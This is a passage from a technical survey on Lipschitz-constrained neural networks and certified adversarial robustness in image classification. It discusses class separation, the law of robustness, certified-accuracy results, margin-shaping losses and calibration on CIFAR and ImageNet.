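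The constraint limits the slope of the scores but not the shape of the boundary. To show this, the researchers trained a network with a constant of 1 to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a curve with very many sharp corners. They also trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. That network fit an arbitrary division of the images despite being smooth, although the limit 2g ≤ M·s still applied to its gaps.

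They attribute these networks' reputation for low accuracy partly to the training loss. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss at an input with signed margin m is ln(1 + e^(−τm)), where τ multiplies the scores and is normally 1. If M = 1 and the nearest inputs of different classes are 1 apart, the margins at those two inputs cannot both exceed 0.5. When both margins are 0.5, the loss at each input is 0.47 even though the predictions are right. With τ = 20, it is about 0.00005.

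When τ is small, the loss is almost linear in m, so training rewards a large average margin and can favour functions like the drifting one above. A larger τ puts more weight on inputs that are misclassified or close to the boundary. With well-chosen settings, a small network with a constant of 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A good smooth classifier can exist without our knowing how to find it, because the ideal boundary is unknown. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) approximates a signed distance function by training a network to separate real data from artificial points that fill the surrounding space. A network may also have too few parameters to represent a stable classifier, a limit studied in *The Price of Robustness*. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*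 (Prach and Lampert, 2024) argues that there may also be too few training examples to learn a robust one.

### How far apart classes are in image datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. They used the l∞ norm, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and compared these distances with the perturbation sizes researchers usually test. Their datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

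The last two columns of the table follow from the limits above, with M measured per unit of l∞ distance. A gap of 1 at every training image requires M to be at least 2/s. Certifying the usual perturbation with a gap of 1 requires M to be at most 1 divided by the perturbation size.

| Dataset | Usual perturbation | Smallest distance between classes (s) | Lowest M that allows a gap of 1 everywhere | Highest M that certifies the perturbation |
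|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 2.7 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 9.4 | 32 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 21 | 32 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 11 | 200 |

In every row the lowest M is below the highest, so the distances between training images allow a classifier to have the largest possible gap and also certify the usual perturbation. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger, with a minimum of 0.220 on CIFAR-10.

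Yang and colleagues also prove that such a classifier exists for any number of separated classes. Suppose different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier computes the distance from the input to each class, divides it by r and predicts the class with the smallest result. For an input that belongs to one of the classes, its own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Each score has a slope of at most 1/r, so the prediction is safe up to a distance of r.

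The separation figures exclude a few images. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, labeled once as a one and once as a five, and another image is very noisy. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the minimum separation to 0.094. Restricted ImageNet contains three pictures that appear with both cat and dog labels, along with two very noisy images. No classifier can fit both labels of the same picture, but cases this rare have little effect on average gaps.

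These measurements cover only certain image datasets, so closer pairs could exist among images that nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. They apply the same reasoning to a well-known theoretical example by Tsipras and colleagues, in which high accuracy rules out robustness. The classes in that example overlap because of random noise, and the conclusion holds only for perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class averages.

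Shuffling the CIFAR-10 labels reduced the smallest distance between classes from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. This suggests that a typical image is far from other classes mostly because any two photographs differ a lot in at least one pixel. The separation does not show that the classes form distinct groups, or that a network could easily learn a smooth boundary between them.

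The l∞ distances are also of little use for judging distances in the l2 norm, which most certificates use. Bhagoji and colleagues studied l2 perturbations with 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Two images of different classes that are no more than 2β apart cannot both be safe against perturbations of size β. The researchers matched as many such pairs as possible, using each image only once. Any classifier must make at least one error on each matched pair, so the number of pairs gives the minimum possible loss. Yang and colleagues report that this minimum is zero at typical perturbation sizes.

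Bhagoji and colleagues then trained networks on attacked images and found that the networks' losses were above the minimum. By their measure, the two CIFAR-10 classes were farther apart than those in the other datasets, because reducing accuracy to chance took much larger perturbations. Yet training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging beyond a perturbation size of 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. If the distance between classes were the main obstacle, CIFAR-10 should have tolerated the largest perturbations. That distance limits a smooth classifier's gap, but it does not explain why the certified radii of trained networks are so far below half the distance.

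## Why limited capacity and data keep gaps below that limit

The distances between images allow much larger gaps than smooth networks have in practice. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 until almost every CIFAR-10 training image had a certified radius of at least 1, which requires a signed margin of at least √2 ≈ 1.41. One of the best recent networks trained on the same data reaches a radius of at least 0.42, or a margin of about 0.6, on less than half of the test images.

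Too little capacity or too little training data could explain the shortfall. Most of the theory is about capacity, but the experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that too little data is the main cause.

### A floor under the margin loss

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that networks with a small Lipschitz constant have too little capacity to give every training example a large margin. Their argument combines a measure of capacity with a measure of how far the margins fall short.

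Rademacher complexity measures the capacity of a family of functions by how well the family can fit random signs. For each of the n training inputs xᵢ, we toss a coin to choose a sign rᵢ of +1 or −1, and then we find the function h in the family that makes the average of rᵢ·h(xᵢ) as large as possible. The complexity is the expected value of this maximum over all coin tosses. A family with only one function has a complexity of 0. If the functions take values between 0 and 1, the complexity is at most 1/2, and a family reaches 1/2 if it can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the training inputs.

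The ramp loss measures how far a signed margin falls short of a threshold γ. It is 1 if the signed margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least γ, and decreases linearly in between. With γ = 0.5, signed margins of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6 give losses of 0, 0, 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.4.

The theorem follows in three steps.

1. Every wrong prediction has a ramp loss of 1, so a classifier's error rate E on new inputs is at most its expected ramp loss on new inputs.
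2. By a standard result, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected ramp loss of every classifier in the family is at most its average on the training set plus 2C plus 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). C is the Rademacher complexity of the family after applying the ramp loss.
3. The average ramp loss on the training set is therefore at least E − 2C − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.016. If the error rate is 20% and C is 0.01, the average training loss must be at least 0.164. This minimum drops to 0.084 if C is 0.05, and there is no minimum if C is 0.1. A family with less capacity therefore has a higher minimum training loss for the same error rate.

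The theorem assumes that the training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, and that the family of classifiers is fixed before anyone sees the data. It also takes the error rate E as given and does not explain why smooth networks make errors. The floor is always below E, so a smooth classifier that made almost no errors would face no limit on its margins.

It also doesn't limit the gap at any particular input. An average ramp loss of 0.164 can mean that the classifier gets 16.4% of the training images wrong and has margins above γ on the rest, or that every image has a margin of 0.836γ. In the first case, the prediction gaps at the misclassified images could be any size, because wrong predictions always have a ramp loss of 1.

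Lai and colleagues connect the floor to smoothness by showing that the complexity C is at most L/γ times the average length of the training inputs. A smaller Lipschitz constant L or a larger threshold γ lowers this bound. The bound requires every function in the family to have the same value at the zero input, and it treats the network's output as a single number.

For images, the bound is much too large to be useful. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image are 0.5, its length is about 28. With L = 1 and γ = 1, the bound on C is also about 28, although C can never exceed 1/2. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 280. In the paper's experiments, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when large margins were rewarded more strongly. The paper attributes this to limited capacity, but the distance between classes or the training loss could also cap the margins.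 The paper's argument is a reason to expect a limit and a good motivation for its loss, which stops rewarding examples that already have large margins, but it does not predict how large the margins will be.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that involves the number of parameters directly. Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters. If the labels are noisy and each input has d dimensions, fitting them with a smooth function takes about n·d. Between these extremes, a function with p parameters that fits the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly √(nd/p). The law has three conditions:

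- The function depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value at almost all inputs. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property.
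- The labels contain noise, and the function fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow. Its average squared error is below the noise variance by some amount ε.

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see when every label is a coin toss between +1 and −1 and the function fits all of them exactly.

1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, it cannot often be +1 and also often be −1. At least one of the two values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
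2. About half of the n labels require the rarer value, so the function fits all of them with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
3. In a family of N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A good fit is therefore very unlikely unless ln N is at least about nd/L².
4. A family with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite family with ln N ≈ p. Solving for L gives √(nd/p).

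CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. If we rescale the images to a typical length of 1 and ignore constants and logarithms, a network with 50,000 parameters needs L ≥ 55, and one with 154 million parameters needs L ≥ 1.

The law also limits the gap. Dividing a function by its own Lipschitz constant gives a function with a constant of 1. If the original outputs on the training set were +1 and −1, the rescaled outputs are at most about √(p/(nd)) in size, which is 0.018 for the network with 50,000 parameters. Béthune and colleagues fitted random labels with a network whose Lipschitz constant was 1. This is consistent with the law because the network only had to get the sign of each score difference right, so its margins could be tiny.

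*The Price of Robustness* proves a version for two-class classifiers. Suppose a classifier's training error is lower, by some fixed amount, than the lowest true error achievable in its family. Then its average normalised gap is at most a constant times √(p/(nd)), apart from a logarithmic factor and a small term that does not depend on p. Of the results on capacity, this one is closest to the claim by Petrov and colleagues, because it limits the prediction gap and is unaffected by output scale.

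In the accompanying experiments, the researchers trained ordinary networks of different widths to at least 99% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set. The average normalised gap grew with width and then levelled off. The networks were poor classifiers, with only about 50% test accuracy, and the researchers had to estimate their Lipschitz constants.

### How far the law applies to image classifiers

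Both versions of the law apply only to models that fit noise, such as wrong labels. A classifier can avoid a steep slope by not fitting a mislabelled image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that one could escape the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. When they apply the law to MNIST, they tentatively suggest that "noise" could also mean the difficult part of the problem, which even good models get wrong, although the theorem does not cover this looser reading.

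The factor d in the lower bound on L depends on assuming isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang proved a lower bound for any distribution on a bounded region, but it is proportional to √(n/p), without the d. With as many parameters as examples, the factor for CIFAR-10 falls from 55 to 1. *The Price of Robustness* lists as an open question how far real datasets satisfy isoperimetry.

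*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes several conditions and gives an explicit bound, L ≥ (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)), where c describes how strongly the inputs concentrate and Q is p times a logarithm, plus a small term. For the CIFAR-10 example with 50,000 parameters and exactly fitted coin-toss labels, the bound guarantees no more than L ≥ 0.055 when c = 1, a thousand times less than the rough figure of 55. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true value could be much higher. For now, the law is better evidence for how L changes with n, d and p than for how large L is in a particular network.

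One of Peter's extensions covers functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with K class scores. The bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector is generally weaker by a factor of √K, or about 3.2 for ten classes, but this factor disappears if the label noise does not depend on the input.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit. Bombari and colleagues (2023) studied two simplified types of network. The first trains only the last layer on top of random features, and it stays fragile however many parameters it has. The second approximates the training of a full network, and about nd parameters are enough for it to fit the data smoothly.

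Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust fit needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured robustness on test images and in the l∞ norm, whereas the law concerns the fit to the training set and the l2 norm.

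### Networks that fit but do not generalise

Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional and a fully connected network, both with L = 1, on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes through the data without random crops or flips. Both networks reached large margins on the training images, which they should have struggled to do if capacity were the main limit. Their certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. Prach and Lampert conclude that "capacity is not the current bottleneck", but add that much larger training sets would need larger networks.

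They also give an example in which a smooth classifier exists but no method can learn it from a realistic amount of data. Each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One extra coordinate contains the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can use the extra coordinate to predict the label perfectly. A robust classifier can't, because a tiny perturbation erases the label from that coordinate, so it has to learn the arbitrary function one combination of +1s and −1s at a time.

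With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 of the ±1 coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and any learned classifier has a robust accuracy below 51% on average. The signed margins are low only because the data are limited. Inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart, so the geometric limit allows a gap of 1 at every input with M = 1.

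CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 strongest components leaves only about 2% of the variance, but a standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. In the remaining directions, an image's distance from the average image is typically only about √0.02 ≈ 14% of its total distance. Unlike a standard network, a network with L = 1 cannot amplify such small differences, so they add little to its gaps.

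The strongest components are large enough to produce wide gaps, but they often do not carry over to new images. The first 16 contain about 72% of the variance, and a network with L = 1 that used only these reached 97% certified accuracy on the training set. With the same components, even a standard network reached only about 43% accuracy on test images.

To measure the effect of data, the researchers trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 while keeping total computation constant. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. The convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well after long training, which suggests that architecture was not the main obstacle.

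### Current certified accuracies

Papers on Lipschitz-limited networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. With L = 1 and the standard certificate, these radii correspond to signed margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The last three columns of the table therefore also show roughly how many test images have margins above those values, although some of the networks use a slightly tighter certificate.

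The figures come from Lai and colleagues, who developed BRONet, and Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt. AOL is an earlier design from 2022. The training data for some of the networks also included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
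| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
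| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10 without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at the smallest radius by 2 points, but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that with still larger networks, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones, and they blame the small dataset.

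Adding generated images, by contrast, helped most at the largest radius, where the required margin is largest. For the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, the images raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. BRONet's gains also grew with the radius, from 5.6 points on clean images to 12.0 at 108/255, although its training settings changed somewhat too. Once LipNeXt had the generated images, doubling its parameters improved accuracy at every radius. A shortage of capacity alone would not explain these results, because extra parameters would then have helped at the larger radii without extra data.

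AOL has about half as many parameters as the larger LipNeXt trained without generated images, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 5.7 points higher, another sign that capacity is not the only limit. Its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower, so it classifies fewer images correctly overall but more with large margins.

Generated images are probably less useful than the same number of real ones. Lai and colleagues used 4 million of them for CIFAR-10, enough to double the training set more than six times, and gained 7.7 points at 36/255. At 5 points per doubling, six doublings would have added 30. Part of the difference must come from the curve flattening, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and Prach and Lampert saw it flatten on MNIST. Brau and colleagues expect more data to keep helping, but not indefinitely.

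Capacity still seems to matter on ImageNet, which has far more training images. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks of different sizes on 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Making a 32-layer network four times wider, from 64 million to 1 billion parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Adding layers helped only up to 64.

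On the full dataset, the network with 2 billion parameters reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million. Certified accuracy was still improving with network size, and Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least five times as many as this network has.

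## What happens to gaps when networks are trained under a Lipschitz limit

The training loss also affects a smooth network's gaps, because it determines which images' margins training pushes up and when it stops pushing. Two networks with the same layers, data and Lipschitz constant can therefore have noticeably different certified accuracies if they are trained with different losses.

### Holding a network to a known constant

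A network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if every layer's is, and orthogonal weight matrices guarantee this for the linear layers. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep weight matrices within this limit. The first and simplest adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the matrix departs from orthogonality, but this only brings the matrix close to the limit. The second is stricter and computes each matrix from unrestricted numbers, using a formula whose result always meets the limit. For example, Lai and colleagues use W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is orthogonal for any matrix V with independent columns. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, instead rescale the weights so that the constant is at most 1 and the matrix ends up close to orthogonal. The third changes the training algorithm so each step moves from one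 orthogonal matrix to another, as in LipNeXt.

The ReLU function, commonly used between linear layers, sets negative values to zero. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but can shrink the signal, so Lipschitz-limited networks often sort small groups of values instead, which preserves the length of the vector. For an overall limit L other than 1, Chiron and colleagues give each of a network's 18 linear and convolutional layers a constant of L^(1/18), which is about 1.22 when L = 35.

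### How cross-entropy distributes the margin

During training, each image influences the network's weights in proportion to the slope of its loss. When only one rival class matters, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at signed margin m has size 1/(1 + e^m). This size is 1/2 on the decision boundary and approaches zero as the margin grows.

An image with certified radius r has a margin of √2·L·r, so the slope falls faster as the radius grows when L is larger. The table shows the slope at four radii as a percentage of its value on the boundary.

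| L | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.42 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 90 | 71 | 39 |
| 4 | 94 | 62 | 17 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 78 | 8 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| 128 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With L = 1, an image with a certified radius of 1 has 39% as much influence as an image on the boundary, and a misclassified image with a signed margin of −0.6 has 129% as much. If correcting the misclassified image would reduce the margins of easier images, four images with a radius of 1 are enough to outweigh it. Training then keeps enlarging margins that are already large, while harder images still have small gaps or wrong predictions.

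With L = 128, an image has little effect on training almost as soon as the network classifies it correctly. The slope is down to 5% at a radius of 0.02, so training does little to move the boundary farther away. The raw gaps can be large, but they are small relative to L. Networks without a Lipschitz limit tend to end up in the same situation because their scores grow during training.

Rescaling the scores changes no predictions, so the same decision boundaries are possible in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in what training favours. Changing L has the same effect as changing τ, the factor by which Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores inside the loss. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the same adjustment to choose between accuracy and robustness in networks that label every pixel instead of the whole image.

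### Losses that distribute it differently

Prach and Lampert's loss has two settings, an offset ξ and a temperature T. It subtracts ξ from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by T, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by T. With one rival class, this gives

T · ln(1 + e^((ξ − m)/T)).

The slope falls to half its maximum when the margin m equals ξ, and T determines how abruptly it falls. As T approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss, max(0, ξ − m), which is zero for every image whose margin exceeds ξ. According to Brau and colleagues, a typical offset ξ is √2·L·ε, the margin needed to certify a radius of ε. They add that a higher temperature T improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

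GloRo, a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an extra class meaning "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, and training applies cross-entropy to all classes, including this one. If L = 1 and ε = 0.25, the added amount is about 0.35. When the two highest original scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the extra class scores only 1.75, so the prediction is certified. When they are 2.0 and 1.8, the extra class has the highest score, 2.15, and the prediction is not certified. With two original classes and a correct prediction, the GloRo loss equals cross-entropy with ln(1 + e^(√2·L·ε)) subtracted from the correct class's score, so it encourages a minimum lead.

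A later method, EMMA, adjusts the offset for each image. Brau and colleagues explain that it requires the full radius against the class that is close, rather than equally against every class. If the network might mistake an image of a cat for a dog, it does not also have to score "cat" far above "truck".

Certificate regularisation, proposed by Singla and colleagues in 2022, rewards the margin m by subtracting γ·max(m, 0) from the cross-entropy loss, where γ sets the strength of the reward. This adds a constant γ to the slope at every correctly classified image, however large its margin, and nothing at misclassified images. With γ = 0.5 and two classes, the slope jumps from 0.5 to 1 as an image crosses the boundary into the correct class. Lai and colleagues argue that this jump makes training unstable, that images with high confidence can dominate the updates, and that the method tends to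 trade clean accuracy for margin.

Their alternative, logit annealing, reduces the influence of images that already have large margins. If p is the probability of the correct class after applying the offset and temperature, the loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · ln p.

The factor (1 − p)^β has little effect on the loss when p is small, but removes almost all of it as p approaches 1. Lai and colleagues usually set T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The slopes for a network with L = 1 and one rival class are as follows, again as percentages of the slope just on the correct side of the boundary.

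| Loss | Margin 0.6 | Margin 1.4 | Margin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71 | 40 | 24 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularisation (γ = 0.5) | 85 | 70 | 62 |
| Cross-entropy with offset 2 and temperature 0.75 | 93 | 74 | 53 |
| Logit annealing | 83 | 30 | 5 |

At a margin of 0.6, which certifies a radius of 0.42, logit annealing gives an image more relative weight than plain cross-entropy does. At a margin of 2.0, it gives the image almost no weight. The method therefore favours moderate margins on many images over very large margins on a few.

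### The measured effect of the loss

Lai and colleagues trained the same small 10-layer convolutional network, with L = 1, using different losses. The table shows the percentages for clean accuracy and for certified accuracy at the three usual radii. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Loss | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 29.2 |
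| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | With certificate regularisation | 48.4 | 34.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6 | 35.4 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0 | 26.3 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | With certificate regularisation | 38.5 | 27.1 | 17.8 | 11.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4 | 28.1 | 18.2 | 11.6 |

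On CIFAR-10, the share of correctly classified test images with a certified radius of at least 108/255 rose from 38% to 42%. The network was no less smooth, so its gaps had not depended on its Lipschitz constant alone. But the gains are modest. In Prach and Lampert's later experiments, doubling the CIFAR-10 training data added about 5 points at the smallest radius, compared with 1.3 points here.

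On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. These medians probably cover only correctly classified images, since fewer than half of all test images were certified at such radii. Certificate regularisation gave the largest variance, 0.100 compared with 0.073 for cross-entropy and 0.080 for logit annealing, and the longest tail of large radii, as one would expect from a loss that keeps rewarding margins that are already large.

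Two other results suggest that the loss mainly moves margin from some images to others. When Lai and colleagues strengthened the annealing on CIFAR-100 by raising β from 1 to 7, certified accuracy fell steadily from 17.2% to 16.1% at the largest radius but stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% at the smallest. On CIFAR-10, adding logit annealing to a medium-sized BRONet raised clean accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7%, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%.

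There was no such trade-off on ImageNet. Logit annealing alone raised an earlier network's clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and its certified accuracy at the three radii by 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 points. Lai and colleagues say the larger benefits on harder datasets support their argument about limited capacity. The results fit that argument, but they would also fit any other explanation for scarce margins.

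### One network trained at different Lipschitz constants

Chiron and colleagues trained a Lipschitz-limited version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with the limit L fixed at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. On CIFAR-10, they trained each setting with three random seeds, for about 2,200 passes through the data per run. They used the same architecture and optimiser throughout.

They also measured calibration, which is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The signed calibration error is the average confidence (the probability of the top class) minus the accuracy, in percentage points, so a negative value means the network is underconfident.

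The table gives the reported results for five of the constants. The fourth and last columns can be calculated from the others. The attack column gives the share of images still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, with perturbations of size 0.5.

| L | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified share of correct predictions (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Signed calibration error | Average confidence (%) |
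|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 89 | 47.5 | −23.0 | 40 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 79 | 51.8 | −13.5 | 65 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 55 | 46.1 | −3.2 | 82 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 36 | 41.9 | +1.5 | 88 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 32.8 | +5.5 | 94 |

Certified accuracy is highest at L = 4. It equals accuracy multiplied by the share of correct predictions that can be certified, and as L rises, accuracy increases but that share falls. From L = 1 to L = 4, accuracy rises by 15 points while the certified share falls from 89% to 79%, so certified accuracy rises. From L = 4 to L = 16, accuracy rises by only 7 points and the certified share drops to 55%, so certified accuracy falls.

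The slopes of the loss help explain both trends. With L = 1, easy images keep so much influence on training that the network misclassifies over a third of the test set. With L = 4, training still puts considerable weight on images with a certified radius of 0.14 (about 36/255), but little on those with a radius of 0.42. With L = 16 or more, training mostly stops enlarging an image's margin before its certified radius reaches 0.14.

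Chiron and colleagues do not report the gaps, but their figures put limits on them. Certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a logit margin of about 0.2·L. With L = 1, 55.9% of the test images had a margin of at least 0.2, and with L = 4, 62.1% had a margin of at least 0.8. The margin that 55.9% of the images reach therefore grew at least fourfold when L grew fourfold. Above L = 4, margins grew more slowly than L. With L = 16, only 47.2% of the images had a margin of at least 3.2, so the margin that 62.1% reach grew less than fourfold. With L = 128, hardly any image had a margin above 25.6.

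The average confidence also limits the average gap between the two highest probabilities. If the top class has probability p, the gap is at least 2p − 1, when the runner-up has all the remaining probability, and at most (10p − 1)/9, when the other nine classes share the remainder equally. The average gap was therefore at most 0.33 with L = 1, at least 0.65 with L = 16 and at least 0.88 with L = 128. The smoothest network had much smaller probability gaps than the least smooth ones, which supports the claim by Petrov and colleagues, but a much larger share of its correct predictions could be certified.

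The certificate understates the robustness of networks with large L. With L = 128, it certifies only 0.8% of the images at a radius of 0.14, but AutoAttack failed on 32.8% of the images with perturbations more than three times as large. Around most images, the scores probably change much more slowly than the global limit allows. The network is also far more robust than the same architecture without a Lipschitz limit, which was 93% accurate on clean images and 0.3% accurate under the same attack.

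### Calibration picks a different constant

A small Lipschitz constant makes a network underconfident because the logits cannot move far enough apart. If the other nine classes are tied, the top logit must lead them by ln 81 ≈ 4.4 to give a probability of 90%. With L = 1, that lead would give a certified radius of 3.1, far beyond what current networks achieve on CIFAR-10.

The underconfidence itself does not affect robustness. Multiplying the trained L = 1 network's logits by about 1.85 calibrated it, and this kind of rescaling leaves every certified radius unchanged. When Chiron and colleagues instead trained networks with different values of L, calibration was best at around L = 32. The two numbers differ because training with a larger L produces a more accurate network, for which higher confidence is justified.

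Their method, LiST, searches for the calibrated constant automatically:

1. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on images held out from training.
2. It divides L by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so its limit becomes tighter, and an underconfident one gets a looser limit.
3. Once L has settled, it fixes L, adds the held-out images to the training data and trains for 100 more passes.

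The search started from values of L between 0.01 and 10 and reached almost the same result each time, about 35 on CIFAR-10. Chiron and colleagues prove that at least one calibrated constant exists if the best temperature changes continuously with L and is below 1 for small L and above 1 for large L. They assume continuity because training does not guarantee it, and they leave open whether there could be more than one calibrated constant.

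The calibrated network had an average calibration error of 0.8 points and was 86.6% accurate, but its certified accuracy was only 34.5%, compared with 62.1% for the network with L = 4. A second table in the paper gives an even lower figure, 25.8%, for the same constant and amount of data.

This happens because certification requires extreme confidence at this value of L. A radius of 36/255 requires a logit lead of 6.9, so the top class must have a probability of at least 99.1%. A calibrated network with 87% accuracy cannot be that confident about most images. With L = 4, the required lead is only 0.8, and a top probability of 20% can be enough.

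This also explains why certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6% when the researchers cut the training set from 50,000 images to 10,000, even though clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%. With less data, the calibrated constant fell from 35 to 16. Certified accuracy rose because the smaller constant moved the network closer to the most robust setting, not because the network got better at finding robust boundaries.

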